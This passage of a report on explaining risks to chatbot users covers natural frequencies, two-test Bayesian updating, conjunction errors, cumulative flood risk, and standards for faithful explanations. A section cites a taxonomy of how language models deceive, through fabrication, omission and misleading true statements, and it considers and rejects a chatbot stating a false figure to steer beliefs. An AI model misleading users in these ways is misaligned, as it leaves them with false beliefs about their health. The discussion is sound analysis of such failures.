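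Percentages can still be useful beside the counts. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, accepts either form for the chance of a single event if the sentence names the group and the period. "Every year 10% of people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" meets that standard, but "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" leaves out both. In the clinic example, this favours one percentage at the end, as in "8 of the 103 people who test positive, or about 8%". Adding percentages at every branch is riskier because some people given natural frequencies already convert them back into percentages and then get lost in the longer calculation.

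The evidence conflicts on how much natural frequencies help readers who are less comfortable with numbers. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who scored high on numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. When McDowell and Jacobs pooled the studies that had measured numeracy, they found that natural frequencies raised the success rate from 4% to 26% among people with low scores and from about 15% to 51% among those with high scores. These studies usually separated low from high scorers at the middle score of their own sample, and many participants were students, so a "low" scorer may be more numerate than many chatbot users. Natural frequencies are still a sensible default for less numerate readers, but the chatbot should use few numbers and should not assume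 that the reader will combine them.

### Matching the format to the question

Natural frequencies have an advantage over percentages only when the reader has to reverse a conditional probability. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* (2024) reports an experiment in which people had to give joint probabilities, such as the chance that a woman has breast cancer and also tests positive. They did better with percentages than with natural frequencies when they read a text or a two-by-two table, but not when they used a tree diagram. This may be because readers have to go back to the whole group to find the correct count, 8 in 1,000 in the clinic example, when the text has just drawn their attention to "8 of 10". A chatbot that answers this kind of question should state the full group again.

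*Making Numbers Meaningful*, a large systematic review by Ancker and colleagues, reports separately on tasks that involve a single probability, because a format that helps someone recall one figure need not help them compare two or combine several. It covers studies that compared at least two formats for health numbers, tested adults without medical training and measured the effects numerically. Those effects include feelings and behaviour, which a format can change without improving understanding. These distinctions are a better basis for a chatbot's choice of format than a general ranking. A commentary by the same team, *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, does not support the idea that such graphics work better than still ones. Developers could easily add them to a chatbot, but would have to test them first.

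### Whether to give the final count

Most of the experiments didn't give participants the answer because the researchers wanted to see whether people could find it. A chatbot can state that "8 of the 103 people who test positive have the infection", or it can give the number of people in each branch and let the reader calculate the answer. The second option seems more educational, and a reader who has done the calculation can repeat it when the facts change.

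The evidence favours having a chatbot state the final answer, because most users would probably not work it out themselves. Sirota and colleagues gave 849 participants a prenatal screening problem, followed by the bare sum it required, "12 out of (12 + 799)". Although 86.7% completed the sum, only 10.0% had solved the word problem. Most could do the arithmetic but did not know which numbers to use. Some studies simplified the problem by giving people only the counts of positive results. McDowell and Jacobs estimated that this raised success with natural frequencies by 12 percentage points, to only about 36%, and their confidence interval included the possibility of no improvement.

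Readers may not believe the answer they are given. In *Previous beliefs affect Bayesian reasoning in conditions fostering gist comprehension* (2023), people's existing beliefs influenced the risks they estimated from data about what prevents or causes a cold. The Dutch woman who dismissed her 12% risk because she was never ill would probably have dismissed "12 in 100" as well. The counts should therefore follow the answer, so that a doubtful reader can check it against them.

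The chatbot can then change one fact and ask whether the 8% should go up, go down or stay the same. Suppose the person was tested because their partner had fallen ill, and 100 in 1,000 people in that situation have the infection. The question requires no arithmetic, and a reader who answers "stay the same" has probably not understood how the base rate affects the risk. The chatbot can then show that 80 infected people now test positive, along with about 86 of the 900 who are not infected, so the chance of infection after a positive result is 48%.

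## Explaining risks that depend on several steps

The clinic in the screening example would normally ask the 103 people with positive results to take another test. Eight of them have the infection, so each person has about an 8% chance of being infected before the second test, up from 1% before the first. A second positive result raises that chance again, and few people can work out by how much. People also misjudge other risks that involve several steps. They can underestimate a harm with many small causes or a small danger repeated for years, and they tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all go wrong together.

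### Two positive tests

Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 329 German students a problem with the same figures as the clinic example. About half were fifth-year medical students and the rest studied psychology. Each student worked in two formats, in random order. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance.

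One format was natural frequencies. To find the chance of infection after two positive results, a student had to apply the test's sensitivity and false-positive rate again to the people who had already tested positive. In that group, about 6 of the 8 infected people test positive again (8 × 0.8 = 6.4), as do about 9 of the 95 uninfected people (95 × 0.096 = 9.1). That leaves 15 people with two positive results, of whom 6, or 40%, have the infection.

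The other format used odds and likelihood ratios. Odds compare the number of people who have the condition with the number who don't, so a base rate of 10 in 1,000 becomes odds of 10 to 990. A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a test result multiplies those odds. For a positive result, it is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate:

P(positive | infected) / P(positive | not infected) = 0.80 / 0.096 ≈ 8.3

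The researchers rounded this to 8. One positive result changes the odds from 10:990 to 80:990, and a second changes them to 640:990. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, so it is 640 / (640 + 990), or 39%.

The two answers differ only because one calculation rounds the counts of people to whole numbers and the other rounds the likelihood ratio. Without rounding, both give 41%, and "about 40%" is precise enough for a patient.

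The better format depended on the number of tests. These are the shares of students who gave the correct answer in the trial by Schulz and colleagues:

| | Natural frequencies | Odds and likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

With natural frequencies, a student solving a one-test problem only has to add. With two tests, the student also has to turn some of the counts back into rates and multiply other counts by them. In a third of the wrong answers to the two-test problem in this format, students repeated their answer for one test. Of the 119 students who solved the one-test problem with natural frequencies, only 12 also solved the two-test problem. With odds, 29 of 71 did, probably because the second step is the same multiplication as the first.

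Even with odds, almost nine in ten students failed the two-test problem, and they found this format harder to understand. Many wrote answers such as "80 to 920", as if the two numbers still had to add up to 1,000. They also rated the same test as more accurate when they read about it in this format. If patients react the same way, telling them that a positive result makes infection "eight times" more likely could strengthen the belief that the result is almost certainly right.

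The phrase is also easy to misuse. *Bayesian Diagnosis of Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, a guide to judging whether a patient has a blocked heart artery, warns that a likelihood ratio multiplies odds, not probabilities. A reader who makes this mistake won't notice after one test, because 8 × 1% is 8%, which is close to the correct figure. After two tests the mistake gives 64% instead of 41%, and after three it gives more than 500%. The guide suggests imagining tickets in a bag. In the clinic example, the bag would start with 10 "infected" tickets and 990 "not infected" ones, and each positive result would multiply the "infected" tickets by eight. The multiplication stays simple and the reader has something to count, though the guide is for doctors and did not test the idea on patients.

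A chatbot can supply the updated counts, which the students in this trial had to work out for themselves. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* (Binder, Krauss and colleagues, 2018) came close to testing whether this helps, in a study of 388 medical students. One problem concerned women with a positive mammogram and a positive ultrasound scan. The text stated that 76 women with cancer and 74 without it had tested positive on both, so the answer was 76 out of 150. Only about 15% of students who were given such counts in text alone solved the problems. A tree diagram with counts raised the figure to 47%, and highlighting the two relevant branches raised it to 67%. When the problems used percentages instead of counts, no more than 13% of students solved them in any version.

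Deleting the irrelevant branches did not help. Students who saw a tree with only the two relevant branches did no better than those who saw the full tree without highlighting, perhaps because they could no longer see the whole situation. A chatbot that can draw should therefore show every branch and highlight the two that end in a double positive. If it can only write text, a table can show the same counts:

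| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone screened | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Positive once | 8 | 95 | 103 |
| Positive twice | 6 | 9 | 15 |

This table lets the reader see why the second result matters so much. The retest clears all but 9 of the 95 uninfected people, but only about two of the infected ones. Binder and colleagues did not test a table like this one.

The chatbot can still use likelihood ratios to check its own counts, since the same factor of 8 applies to people with different base rates. For someone whose partner is ill, with a base rate of 100 in 1,000, the odds start at 100:900 and reach 6,400:900 after two positive results. That is a chance of 88%, and the counts should give the same figure.

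Both calculations assume that the two tests don't share a source of false positives, such as the harmless antibody mentioned earlier. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic for two tests on the same body, and cite evidence that people make it unless told otherwise. *Health Economic Decision Tree Models of Diagnostics for Dummies*, a 2020 primer for people who model the costs and benefits of tests, also warns that ignoring the link between tests can give wrong results.

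The error can be large. Suppose 50 of the clinic's 95 false positives come from such an antibody, which triggers the test every time. All 50 people will test positive again, along with about 2 of the other 45. Only 6 of the 58 people with two positive results have the infection, or about 10%, which is only slightly more than after one test. A patient who reads only "40%" has no reason to suspect this or to ask whether the second test works differently from the first.

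### Several causes of one harm

Listing the causes of a harm can make it seem less likely, even though the list doesn't change its probability. The psychologists Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor found this in 13 experiments published in 2023 and called it the unlikelihood effect. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) describes one of their scenarios, in which everyone has a 58% chance of a flea bite that causes an infection. Some participants read that a single kind of flea caused all the infections. Others read a list of seven kinds, each accounting for about 8 percentage points of that risk, and judged the infection to be less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor suggested that small numbers prompt people to think about how unlikely the harm is.

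Ingendahl and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that most people who read the list still gave a rating near 58 on a scale from 0 to 100, but a minority gave very low ratings and pulled the average down. The researchers then repeated the flea experiment and asked people to explain their answers. Among those who had read the list, 61% mentioned the 58% total, compared with 84% of the others. The unlikelihood effect appeared only among people who didn't mention the total, and it was large. Some had averaged the seven percentages, which gives about 8%.

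People could have invented these explanations after choosing a low rating, so the team also tested remedies, with about 400 people in each experiment. Without help, the list lowered ratings by 0.70 standard deviations. A pie chart of the causes reduced the effect to 0.23. The effect disappeared when people first solved a similar problem, in which they read what percentage of a city's residents owned each make of car and worked out how many owned any car.

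The remedies reduced the effect less in other scenarios. One scenario listed 21 ways a lack of vitamin B12 could harm the immune system but didn't state the total chance of 96%. A pie chart reduced the effect there from 1.39 to 0.87 standard deviations. In another, pollen from two plants could cause an allergic reaction, with chances of 46% and 40%. A practice problem reduced that effect from 0.85 to 0.37 standard deviations. Some of the effect remained even among people who could recall the total, so losing track of the total is only part of the explanation. Karmarkar and Kupor's account may explain some of the rest.

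Older research found that listing causes had the opposite effect. In a 1994 study by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, one group estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States had natural causes. Another group estimated 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attacks and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. Psychologists call this increase in perceived likelihood when an event is broken into parts an unpacking effect.

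The two findings probably differ because the participants had different tasks. Those who judged causes of death had no figures, so they relied on what came to mind, and naming a cause such as cancer made them think of it. The flea scenario supplied every figure, so people didn't have to recall any causes, but they could combine the figures wrongly. Ingendahl and colleagues add that Tversky and Koehler's theory can also predict a lower judgement in some conditions, for instance when people group very similar causes together, as they might with seven kinds of flea. If this is right, a chatbot may make a harm seem more likely than it is by listing the causes without numbers, or less likely by giving a small percentage for each cause. It can guard against both errors by stating the total probability.

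Stating the total once at the start may not be enough, because many readers of the flea scenario saw it there and still lost track of it. The chatbot should repeat the total after the list and say that the parts add up to it. It can also group minor causes into one entry so that readers don't have to follow 21 small numbers.

Percentages for causes that can overlap don't simply add up. The flea percentages do because each infection comes from one bite, but a traveller can meet both a traffic jam and a long security queue on the same day. With the earlier figures of 10% and 5%, the total chance of missing the flight is 14.5%, and a reader who adds the two and gets 15% will suspect a mistake. Counts show why the total is lower. Out of 200 trips, the traveller misses 19 flights because of a jam alone, 9 because of a queue alone and 1 because of both, which makes 29 missed flights, or 14.5%.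 A pie chart of the causes also needs a separate slice for "both".

### When every step has to happen

Like some language models, people often break the rule that two things together can't be more likely than either one alone. The best-known example is the Linda problem, which Tversky devised with Daniel Kahneman. It describes an outspoken woman who cared about discrimination as a student, and many people think she is more likely to be "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" than "a bank teller". Psychologists call this a conjunction error. People judge only which description is more likely, so their answers can't show how far their estimates are from the truth.

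Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, measured how much people overestimate the chance of two events both happening, using boxes of marbles on a computer screen. Students learned the mix in each box by watching marbles come out. They estimated the chance of drawing a certain kind of marble from one box, and of drawing certain kinds from two boxes at once. In the first experiment, with 29 students, estimates for one marble were 3 to 4 percentage points too high on average, and estimates for two were 17 to 18 points too high. After more practice, students became better at ranking the pairs from least to most likely, but they overestimated the pairs' chances just as much.

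The researchers think that many people average the two probabilities when they should multiply them, and that they give more weight to the smaller one. The version they tested was:

estimate = 0.8 × smaller probability + 0.2 × larger probability

For chances of 50% and 80%, this gives 56%, while the correct answer is 40%. An average can never be lower than the smaller number, so anyone who uses this rule will overestimate. The rule predicted most students' estimates better than multiplication did when the students had to work from memory. Applied to the cold house, with a 10% chance of a power cut and a 5% chance that the generator fails, the rule gives 6%, twelve times the correct figure of 0.5%. Nilsson and colleagues did not test this example, but it shows why averaging matters most for rare failures, where the product of two small chances is much smaller than either one.

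In a second experiment with 41 students, about half could see their own estimates for the single marbles while they judged the pairs. They overestimated the pairs by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 20 for the others. By the last round, 8 of the 20 students who could see their estimates almost never made a conjunction error, but 6 made one in more than 90% of their answers. Students who averaged the two estimates did so more consistently when they could see them, and made more conjunction errors than similar students who couldn't. The samples were small, but the pattern suggests that showing a reader "10%" and "5%" side by side could help some people and lead others to make the mistake more often.

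A chatbot should therefore show how one step limits the next. For example, it can say that out of 200 winters, 20 have a power cut, and the generator fails in 1 of those 20, so the house goes cold in 1 winter out of 200. Each group of winters is part of the one before it, so the final risk cannot seem larger than the risk of a power cut. The evidence that counts help with this kind of question is mixed. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* cites one researcher who improved answers to the Linda problem by asking people to imagine 200 women who fit her description, and another study that found no consistent benefit from frequency questions. The paper's own experiment found that percentages sometimes work better for such questions, so the chatbot can add "or 0.5%" at the end.

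People who know to multiply can make the opposite mistake and get a figure that is far too low. The same article describes the case of Sally Clark, a British mother convicted of murdering two of her babies. The court heard that sudden infant death syndrome, an unexplained death in the first year of life, occurs in about 1 in 8,500 cases. Multiplying that figure by itself gave about 1 in 72 million for two such deaths. But the two deaths were not independent. A second such death in a family is 4.3 times as likely after a first, which raises the probability to about 1 in 17 million. Clark spent three years in prison before her release.

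Even 1 in 17 million was the wrong number for the jury. Two babies had already died, so the jury needed to know how often two such deaths in one family turn out to be murder. Double murder is also very rare, and the small chance of two natural deaths means little until it is compared with the chance of two murders. A user who asks a chatbot whether a run of bad luck can really be a coincidence needs the same kind of comparison. Multiplying the steps gives only the chance of the coincidence, and the user also needs the chance of the alternative explanation.

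### Small risks that build up

A house with a 1% yearly risk of flooding has a 26% risk over thirty years, as calculated earlier, and most people would probably guess less. *Narrative visualizations* (Fansher, Walls and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research in which people underestimated cumulative risk on average. It also cites a flood-risk study suggesting that this average combines a large group who guess far too low with another group who guess slightly too high. As in the flea example, the average may describe hardly anyone. The people who most need help could be those who mistake the yearly figure for the risk over the whole period.

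Fansher and colleagues tested whether a step-by-step picture would help. On the day before Thanksgiving in 2020, before COVID-19 vaccines were available, they showed 1,592 Americans information about a dinner for ten people in a community where 4% were infected. One group saw a bar chart showing a 40% risk that someone at the table was infected. Another saw a narrative visualisation, a short series of pictures with explanations that built up to the same figure. The remaining groups read a personal story about catching COVID at a holiday dinner, with or without the chart. The analysis covered the 532 people who planned to eat with someone outside their household.

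The bar chart lowered people's concern by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, although they remembered the risk about as well as the other groups did. Concern did not fall among people who saw the step-by-step version, but the difference between the two groups did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance. The story raised concern the most. A few weeks later, the groups did not differ in the risk they remembered or in whether they had changed their plans.

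The researchers repeated the experiment in 2022 with an imaginary disease and a grid of icons instead of the bar chart. This time, people who saw the step-by-step version were about as concerned as people who saw the grid alone, but they rated their own understanding about 12 points higher and their trust in the data about 9 points higher.

Those ratings show that people felt they understood the risk, but don't prove that they did. The 40% figure they learned was also probably too high, because it comes from multiplying 4% by ten, the same shortcut that overstated the flood risk earlier. If the guests' infections are independent, the risk is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34%. If some guests live together and infect one another, it is even lower. A clear series of steps can make a wrong answer more convincing, so a chatbot needs to check the calculation before explaining it.

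It should also state the total risk. Parmar and Thomas argue against expecting people to work out cumulative risk in their heads. They cite research in which experienced aviation staff knew that weather forecasts were uncertain but still failed to account for that uncertainty properly in their decisions.

A single total may hide how a risk grows over time. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* lists several ways to show this, including the chance at one future date, the chance at several dates and the chance over a lifetime. Giving the chance at several dates suits the flood example, where the risk is 1 in 100 next year, about 10 in 100 over ten years and 26 in 100 over thirty. According to the guide, most medical trials follow patients for only a few years. If a chatbot turns a two-year risk of a side effect into a lifetime risk, it should say that it is assuming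 the risk stays constant.

Official language can make a repeated risk harder to understand. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any given year, but the name sounds like it means one flood per century. If the years are independent, a particular century has a 37% chance of no such flood, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. Someone whose street flooded last winter could conclude from the name that the next flood is 99 years away, even though the risk next winter is still 1%.

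A chatbot can replace the term "100-year flood" with "a flood this high has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, and about a 1 in 4 chance of happening at least once during a 30-year mortgage". Readers may dismiss the danger if they see only the yearly figure, or think a flood is likely soon if they see only the 30-year figure. The argument for this wording is based on arithmetic, not tests with readers, so a developer should still check what readers believe after seeing it.

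### Putting the answer in order

For most of these risks, a sensible answer starts with the total and names the group or period it applies to. It then follows one imagined group through the steps, repeats the total, and ends with the assumption most likely to change it. None of the experiments above compared this order with another, so the order itself is an inference from what went wrong in them. For someone with two positive results from the clinic, the answer could be:

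> About 40 in 100 people who test positive twice in this screening programme have the infection. Suppose 1,000 people come for screening, and 10 of them have the infection. On the first test, 8 of those 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the 990 people who don't have it. All 103 take a second test. About 6 of the 8 infected people test positive again, and so do about 9 of the 95 others. That makes 15 people with two positive results, and 6 of those 15, or 40 in 100, have the infection. This assumes that the two tests don't make the same mistakes. If something harmless in your blood can set off both, your chance could be much lower, perhaps 10 in 100. The clinic can tell you whether the second test works differently. If you took the test because you had symptoms or because someone close to you was ill, your chance is probably higher than 40 in 100.

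The updated counts have the most support. With them, readers don't have to do the calculation that nearly all of Schulz's students failed, and Binder's results favour adding a tree with the two relevant branches highlighted. But neither study gave people a finished answer to read, and nor did the single-test experiments. The case for repeating the total is inferred from the flea experiments, in which people who mentioned the total were not misled by the list. The warning about shared mistakes follows from the mathematics, but it is unclear whether patients would act on it. The answer leaves out odds because students found them harder to understand.

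A third positive result would leave only about 5 infected people and 1 uninfected person out of the original 1,000, so the imagined group would need to be larger. Starting with 10,000 people leaves about 60 with three positive results, of whom 51 (85%) have the infection.

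## Specifying a faithful explanation

The clinic's leaflet can leave a patient believing they have an 80% chance of infection even though every figure in it is correct, so a check for false statements would not catch the problem. A faithful explanation leaves its reader with beliefs that match the evidence, including its uncertainty. The developer therefore has to decide what counts as misleading and how a grader could recognise it.

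### How true sentences mislead

The clinic could truthfully tell its patients that the test gives the right result for 90% of people. Of the 1,000 people screened, 8 infected people test positive and 895 uninfected people test negative, which makes 903 correct results. But a patient who tests positive will probably take the 90% to describe their own result, and only 8% of positive results are correct. The 90% is also a poor measure of the test's quality, since a useless test that came back negative for everyone would be right for 99% of people.

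Leaving out the reference class lets readers supply their own. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* gives the example of a doctor who tells patients that fluoxetine, an antidepressant, carries a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem. The doctor means 30 to 50 of every 100 patients who take the drug, but a patient may expect problems in 30% of their own sexual encounters. Leaving out the time period causes similar errors, such as mistaking a yearly risk for a lifetime one.

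News reports can leave out the group altogether. EbM-Netzwerk (2020), a German network for evidence-based medicine, criticised leading media for describing the risk of COVID-19 for months with totals of people "infected" and dead, without a denominator. Most of the "infections" were reported positive tests, and readers could not tell how many were true positives or how ill the people were.

Readers can't tell how large a danger is from a relative risk alone, as in the headline that describes a 14% risk as "40% higher". One-sided framing is harder to spot because readers can work out the missing half from the half they are given. If 90 in 100 patients survive an operation, 10 in 100 die, yet people often choose more cautiously when they read about survival and accept more risk when they read about deaths. The primer for decision aids notes that this effect varies between clinical situations.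 It also describes a study in which calling a test result "positive" or "abnormal" changed people's sense of risk and their plans more than the numerical result alone did.

A true reassurance can mislead if it covers only one of the ways a harm can happen. Suppose the town builds a wall that keeps the river out completely. "The river can no longer flood your house" is then true, but heavy rain still overwhelms the drains and floods the house in 0.5% of years, which leaves a 14% chance of at least one flood over thirty years.

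*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways language models mislead people into three mechanisms. Fabrication is producing false content, such as an invented base rate. Omission is leaving out relevant true information, such as the risk from the drains. Pragmatic distortion is misleading people with technically true statements, through framing, emphasis or what the wording implies, such as telling a patient with a positive result that the test is right for 90% of people.

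Their definition of deception covers any output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, whatever its cause. For example, a model might falsely tell a user that there is strong evidence a supplement treats anxiety because the sentence resembles its training text, because training rewarded agreement with users, or because it has a goal that the user's false belief would serve. The user is equally misled in each case, though the remedy depends on the cause.

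Shi and colleagues then examined 50 benchmarks used to compare models. All 50 tested fabrication and 18% tested omission. Only three touched on pragmatic distortion, and none focused on it. Testing for omission requires a statement of what the answer should have included, and testing for pragmatic distortion requires a judgment about what a reader would infer, so a specification for risk explanations has to supply both.

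### Rules for people who write health information

Human writers already have detailed rules for much of this. *Leitlinie evidenzbasierte Gesundheitsinformation* (Lühnen, Albrecht and colleagues, 2017) is a German guideline for anyone who produces health information. The guideline group searched for studies that compared ways of presenting the same facts, graded the quality of those studies and voted on each recommendation. Writers must follow a strong recommendation, should follow a weaker one and may follow an open one.

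The guideline strongly recommends against describing a risk in words alone. This recommendation is based on 15 studies with 3,531 participants, in which people badly overestimated risks described with words such as "rare" or "frequent". People who saw numbers also overestimated the risks, but by less. They were more willing to take a medicine too, which the guideline group attributed to a more realistic idea of its side effects. The guideline also strongly recommends giving absolute risks for benefits and harms, and writers may add relative risks. Under the guideline, writers should also state a test's positive predictive value directly.

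Other rules have weaker support. The recommendation to use equal denominators relies on a single American study, in which 1,181 people read tables of facts about two medicines, and the difference it found was small. Lühnen and colleagues considered making no recommendation, but decided to include this one, partly because unequal denominators are an easy way to sway readers. Writers who depart from the rule should explain why and point out the change. The guideline also requires certain content, including the chances of false positives and false negatives, the option of no treatment and any gaps in the evidence. These requirements come from ethical principles and did not go through the same review of studies.

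In 1998 the European Commission tried to fix the meaning of five terms for how often side effects occur by assigning each a number or range. A side effect is "very common" if it affects at least 1 in 10 patients, "common" from 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10, "uncommon" from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100, "rare" from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000, and "very rare" below that. A side effect that affects 2 in 100 patients is therefore officially common. Lühnen and colleagues cite a German survey in which even doctors, pharmacists and lawyers could not match the words to the right percentages. Germany's medicines regulator requires the number beside the word. A chatbot that repeats "common" from a leaflet should also give the number, since its user has no reason to know the official meaning.

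Researchers have also turned the German guideline into a marking scheme for chatbots, called ebmNucleus. In *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*, Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025) scored answers about breast and prostate cancer screening with it and with MAPPinfo, an older scheme designed for websites and brochures. An answer earned the top mark of three points for interpreting a test result if it did something like give the positive predictive value. It earned the lowest mark if it mentioned no limits of the test, or only the chance that the test misses a cancer. Warning about missed cancers isn't enough, because someone who has just tested positive needs to hear about false alarms.

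The chatbots scored poorly, but the raters also found the criteria hard to apply. In the first of the two studies, agreement between two independent raters was only 0.41 with MAPPinfo and 0.38 with ebmNucleus, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An experienced third rater had to settle the disagreements. The two schemes also ranked answers differently, with a correlation of 0.45 in one study and 0.31 in the other. One reason is that ebmNucleus gives much more weight to benefits and harms, while MAPPinfo also gives credit for details such as naming the author. Criteria such as "neutral" and "balanced" leave a lot to the rater's judgment, whereas two people can easily agree on whether an answer gives the chance of disease after a positive result.

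### What developers ask of their models

AI companies publish their own rules, which cover every subject a user might raise. According to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow such rules, Anthropic trains its Claude models using a "constitution" of behavioural principles and has described the Claude 4 models as trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI calls it a target that its models do not yet fully meet (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026).

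The Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority. A model can adjust its default tone and style when the context suggests it, but only an explicit instruction can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. A worried user's tone can therefore justify a gentler explanation, but not a lower risk estimate. The rule against lying also applies here, since the model should be polite without telling white lies that go against the user's interests. Under "Seek the truth together", models should also not steer users with an agenda and, in OpenAI's summary, should "clarify assumptions and uncertain details".

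These principles rule out several of the misleading sentences above, at least in spirit. But a model could follow every principle as it understood it and still quote the 80% sensitivity to a patient who has tested positive. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem, calling "be honest" a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". It also says that explicit rules may never fully capture some skills, including communicating uncertainty well.

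OpenAI's advice on writing rules is more useful here than its rules. A rule should allow one person to write an answer to a realistic question that another person recognises as clearly following or clearly breaking it. The Model Spec also pairs good answers with bad ones, usually for borderline questions. This method suits risk explanations well because every sentence in the bad answer can be true, so comparing it with the good one shows what the rule requires beyond truthfulness.

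### Judging an explanation by what readers believe

A different kind of standard ignores the wording and looks at the result. An explanation is faithful if, after reading it, people's beliefs about each branch and about the total match the evidence. To make this measurable, a developer sets an acceptable range for each belief, from a low value L to a high value H, and asks readers for their own estimate b. The explanation works for a reader if

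L ≤ b ≤ H

holds for the total and for every branch that matters. Its score is the share of readers for whom it works. For the clinic's figure of 7.8%, a range of 5% to 12% would allow for rounding and imperfect memory, and would exclude both a reader who repeats the 1% base rate and one who repeats the 80% sensitivity. Small risks need ranges based on ratios, because 0.1% and 1% are less than one percentage point apart although one is ten times the other.

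The branches matter because people can accept the right figure for the wrong reason. A patient might accept the 8% after concluding that the test is wrong 92% of the time. That patient would also dismiss a negative result, although 895 of the clinic's 897 negative results are correct. Readers need to know that most positive results come from people without the infection and that a negative result is nearly always right, but they don't need to memorise the number of false positives, which is 95 here.

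The German guideline is closer to this kind of standard than it first appears. When Lühnen and colleagues weighed the evidence, they treated readers' understanding, sense of risk and knowledge as decisive, and gave little weight to whether people liked or trusted a text. Most of their rules about numbers therefore summarize what readers in earlier studies came to believe, but some of those readers had a different task. For example, the guideline allows percentages instead of natural frequencies for risks above 1% because percentages did slightly better in the study of medicine facts, where each figure described a single event. A writer who applied this rule when explaining how to calculate what a positive test result means would give up natural frequencies, which make such problems easier to solve.

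An average can also hide differences between readers. If the true chance of infection is 8%, but half the readers of an explanation believe it is 1% and the other half believe it is 15%, their average answer is correct even though none of them has understood the risk. The score above counts individual readers for this reason, but an explanation could still score well overall while failing nearly everyone who struggles with numbers. The primer for decision aids cites a survey in which a quarter of Americans could not say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 was the largest risk. Pictures help many people with weak number skills, but those who also find graphs hard to read may do better with the numbers alone. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can change its explanation to suit the user, so a developer can reasonably require it to succeed with each group separately.

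Readers' final beliefs also depend on what they believed beforehand, so those beliefs alone can't show how good an explanation is. Suppose one patient begins at 80%, reads a clear explanation and ends at 30%, while another has already learned the right figure of 8% from a nurse, reads a muddled explanation and stays at 8%. The muddled explanation would score better on final beliefs. The developer therefore needs to compare readers with similar people who saw only the leaflet, to measure how much the explanation contributed. Some readers who seem stubborn are also right to keep a higher estimate. A patient whose partner has the infection has a chance of about 48%, and should not come down to 8% because a chatbot described the average person at the clinic.

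A user's false beliefs also affect what an answer has to include. Suppose a user mistakenly writes that they have an 80% chance of infection and asks how to tell their family. A chatbot could give kind, sensible and true advice about the conversation without correcting the 80%. Under Shi and colleagues' definition, such replies are deceptive if they systematically maintain a false belief. The chatbot should correct the figure before giving the advice, because the user may otherwise frighten their family needlessly. It can't be responsible for mistakes that the user never reveals, but it can expect the most common one, which here is confusing the test's sensitivity with the chance of infection.

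The hardest case for a standard based only on readers' beliefs is a false statement that produces a correct belief. Suppose the true risk is 8 in 100, and tests show that readers tend to double any risk they read about. A chatbot could then write "4 in 100" to lead readers to the correct figure. A defender of this wording could argue that communication is about what people understand, and that the chatbot has only corrected for a known distortion.

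A reader who takes the 4% literally ends up with half the true risk. If a nurse uses it to work out the chance after a second positive test, she gets 26% instead of 41%. The 4% also doesn't match the counts behind it, 8 of 103 people, so a careful reader who checks will stop trusting the rest of the answer. A belief test could catch these problems by asking readers about the second test, the counts and what the clinic's data show, but no test can ask about every later use of a number. Requiring every statement to be accurate covers the uses that nobody thought to test. Rounding 7.8% to "about 8 in 100" meets this requirement because "about" shows that the number is rounded.

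Content rules aren't enough on their own either. An answer could open with the 80%, spend two paragraphs on how the test works and give the correct 8 in 100 near the end. It would contain every required fact, but many people would still remember the 80%. Content rules are easy enough to apply to every answer, and they protect readers from convenient falsehoods. Testing with readers takes longer and covers only a sample of answers, but it can show when accurate statements leave people with the wrong idea. A developer needs both, and no improvement in readers' beliefs can justify an inaccurate answer.

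### Short answers and people who don't want numbers

Covering everything the German guideline requires would take several pages. Besides the chances already mentioned, the required content includes the purpose of the test or treatment, the outlook without it, costs, the medical, social and financial consequences, and the next steps. Few people want all that in reply to a single question, and a long answer can make the figure they asked for hard to find. Human writers also have to choose how much to include, and EbM-Netzwerk accepts formats ranging from short overviews to detailed decision aids.

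A workable rule is to keep a fact in the first answer if omitting it would move the reader's estimate outside the acceptable range or change what they do next. The effect of a partner's infection belongs in the answer because it raises the chance from 8% to 48%. The answer can omit the exact false-positive rate of 9.6% once it has given the count of 95 people. The chance that the test misses an infection matters mainly to someone with a negative result. If the second test costs money, the answer should include the price because it could affect whether the person gets tested again. The chatbot can offer to explain everything else, so that the user knows there is more to ask about.

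Some people don't want numbers at all. The primer for decision aids notes that some patients prefer words, although patients understand risks more accurately from numbers, and the German guideline forbids describing risks in words alone. But Lühnen and colleagues also hold that information must be offered and that nobody has to accept it. In their view, what a patient decides does not matter as long as the decision is informed. A chatbot can reconcile these positions by mentioning once that it has a figure, explaining how the figure might help, and then respecting the person's answer.

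It should then choose words that someone can check. "Unlikely" has no fixed meaning, whereas "most people who test positive in this programme do not have the infection" is false if the chance of infection after a positive test exceeds 50%. "More likely than before the test" can also be checked. Together, the two statements convey much of what the patient needs without numbers, and a developer can test them by asking readers whether most people with a positive result are infected. For the patient whose partner is ill, the honest wording would be "about as likely as not".

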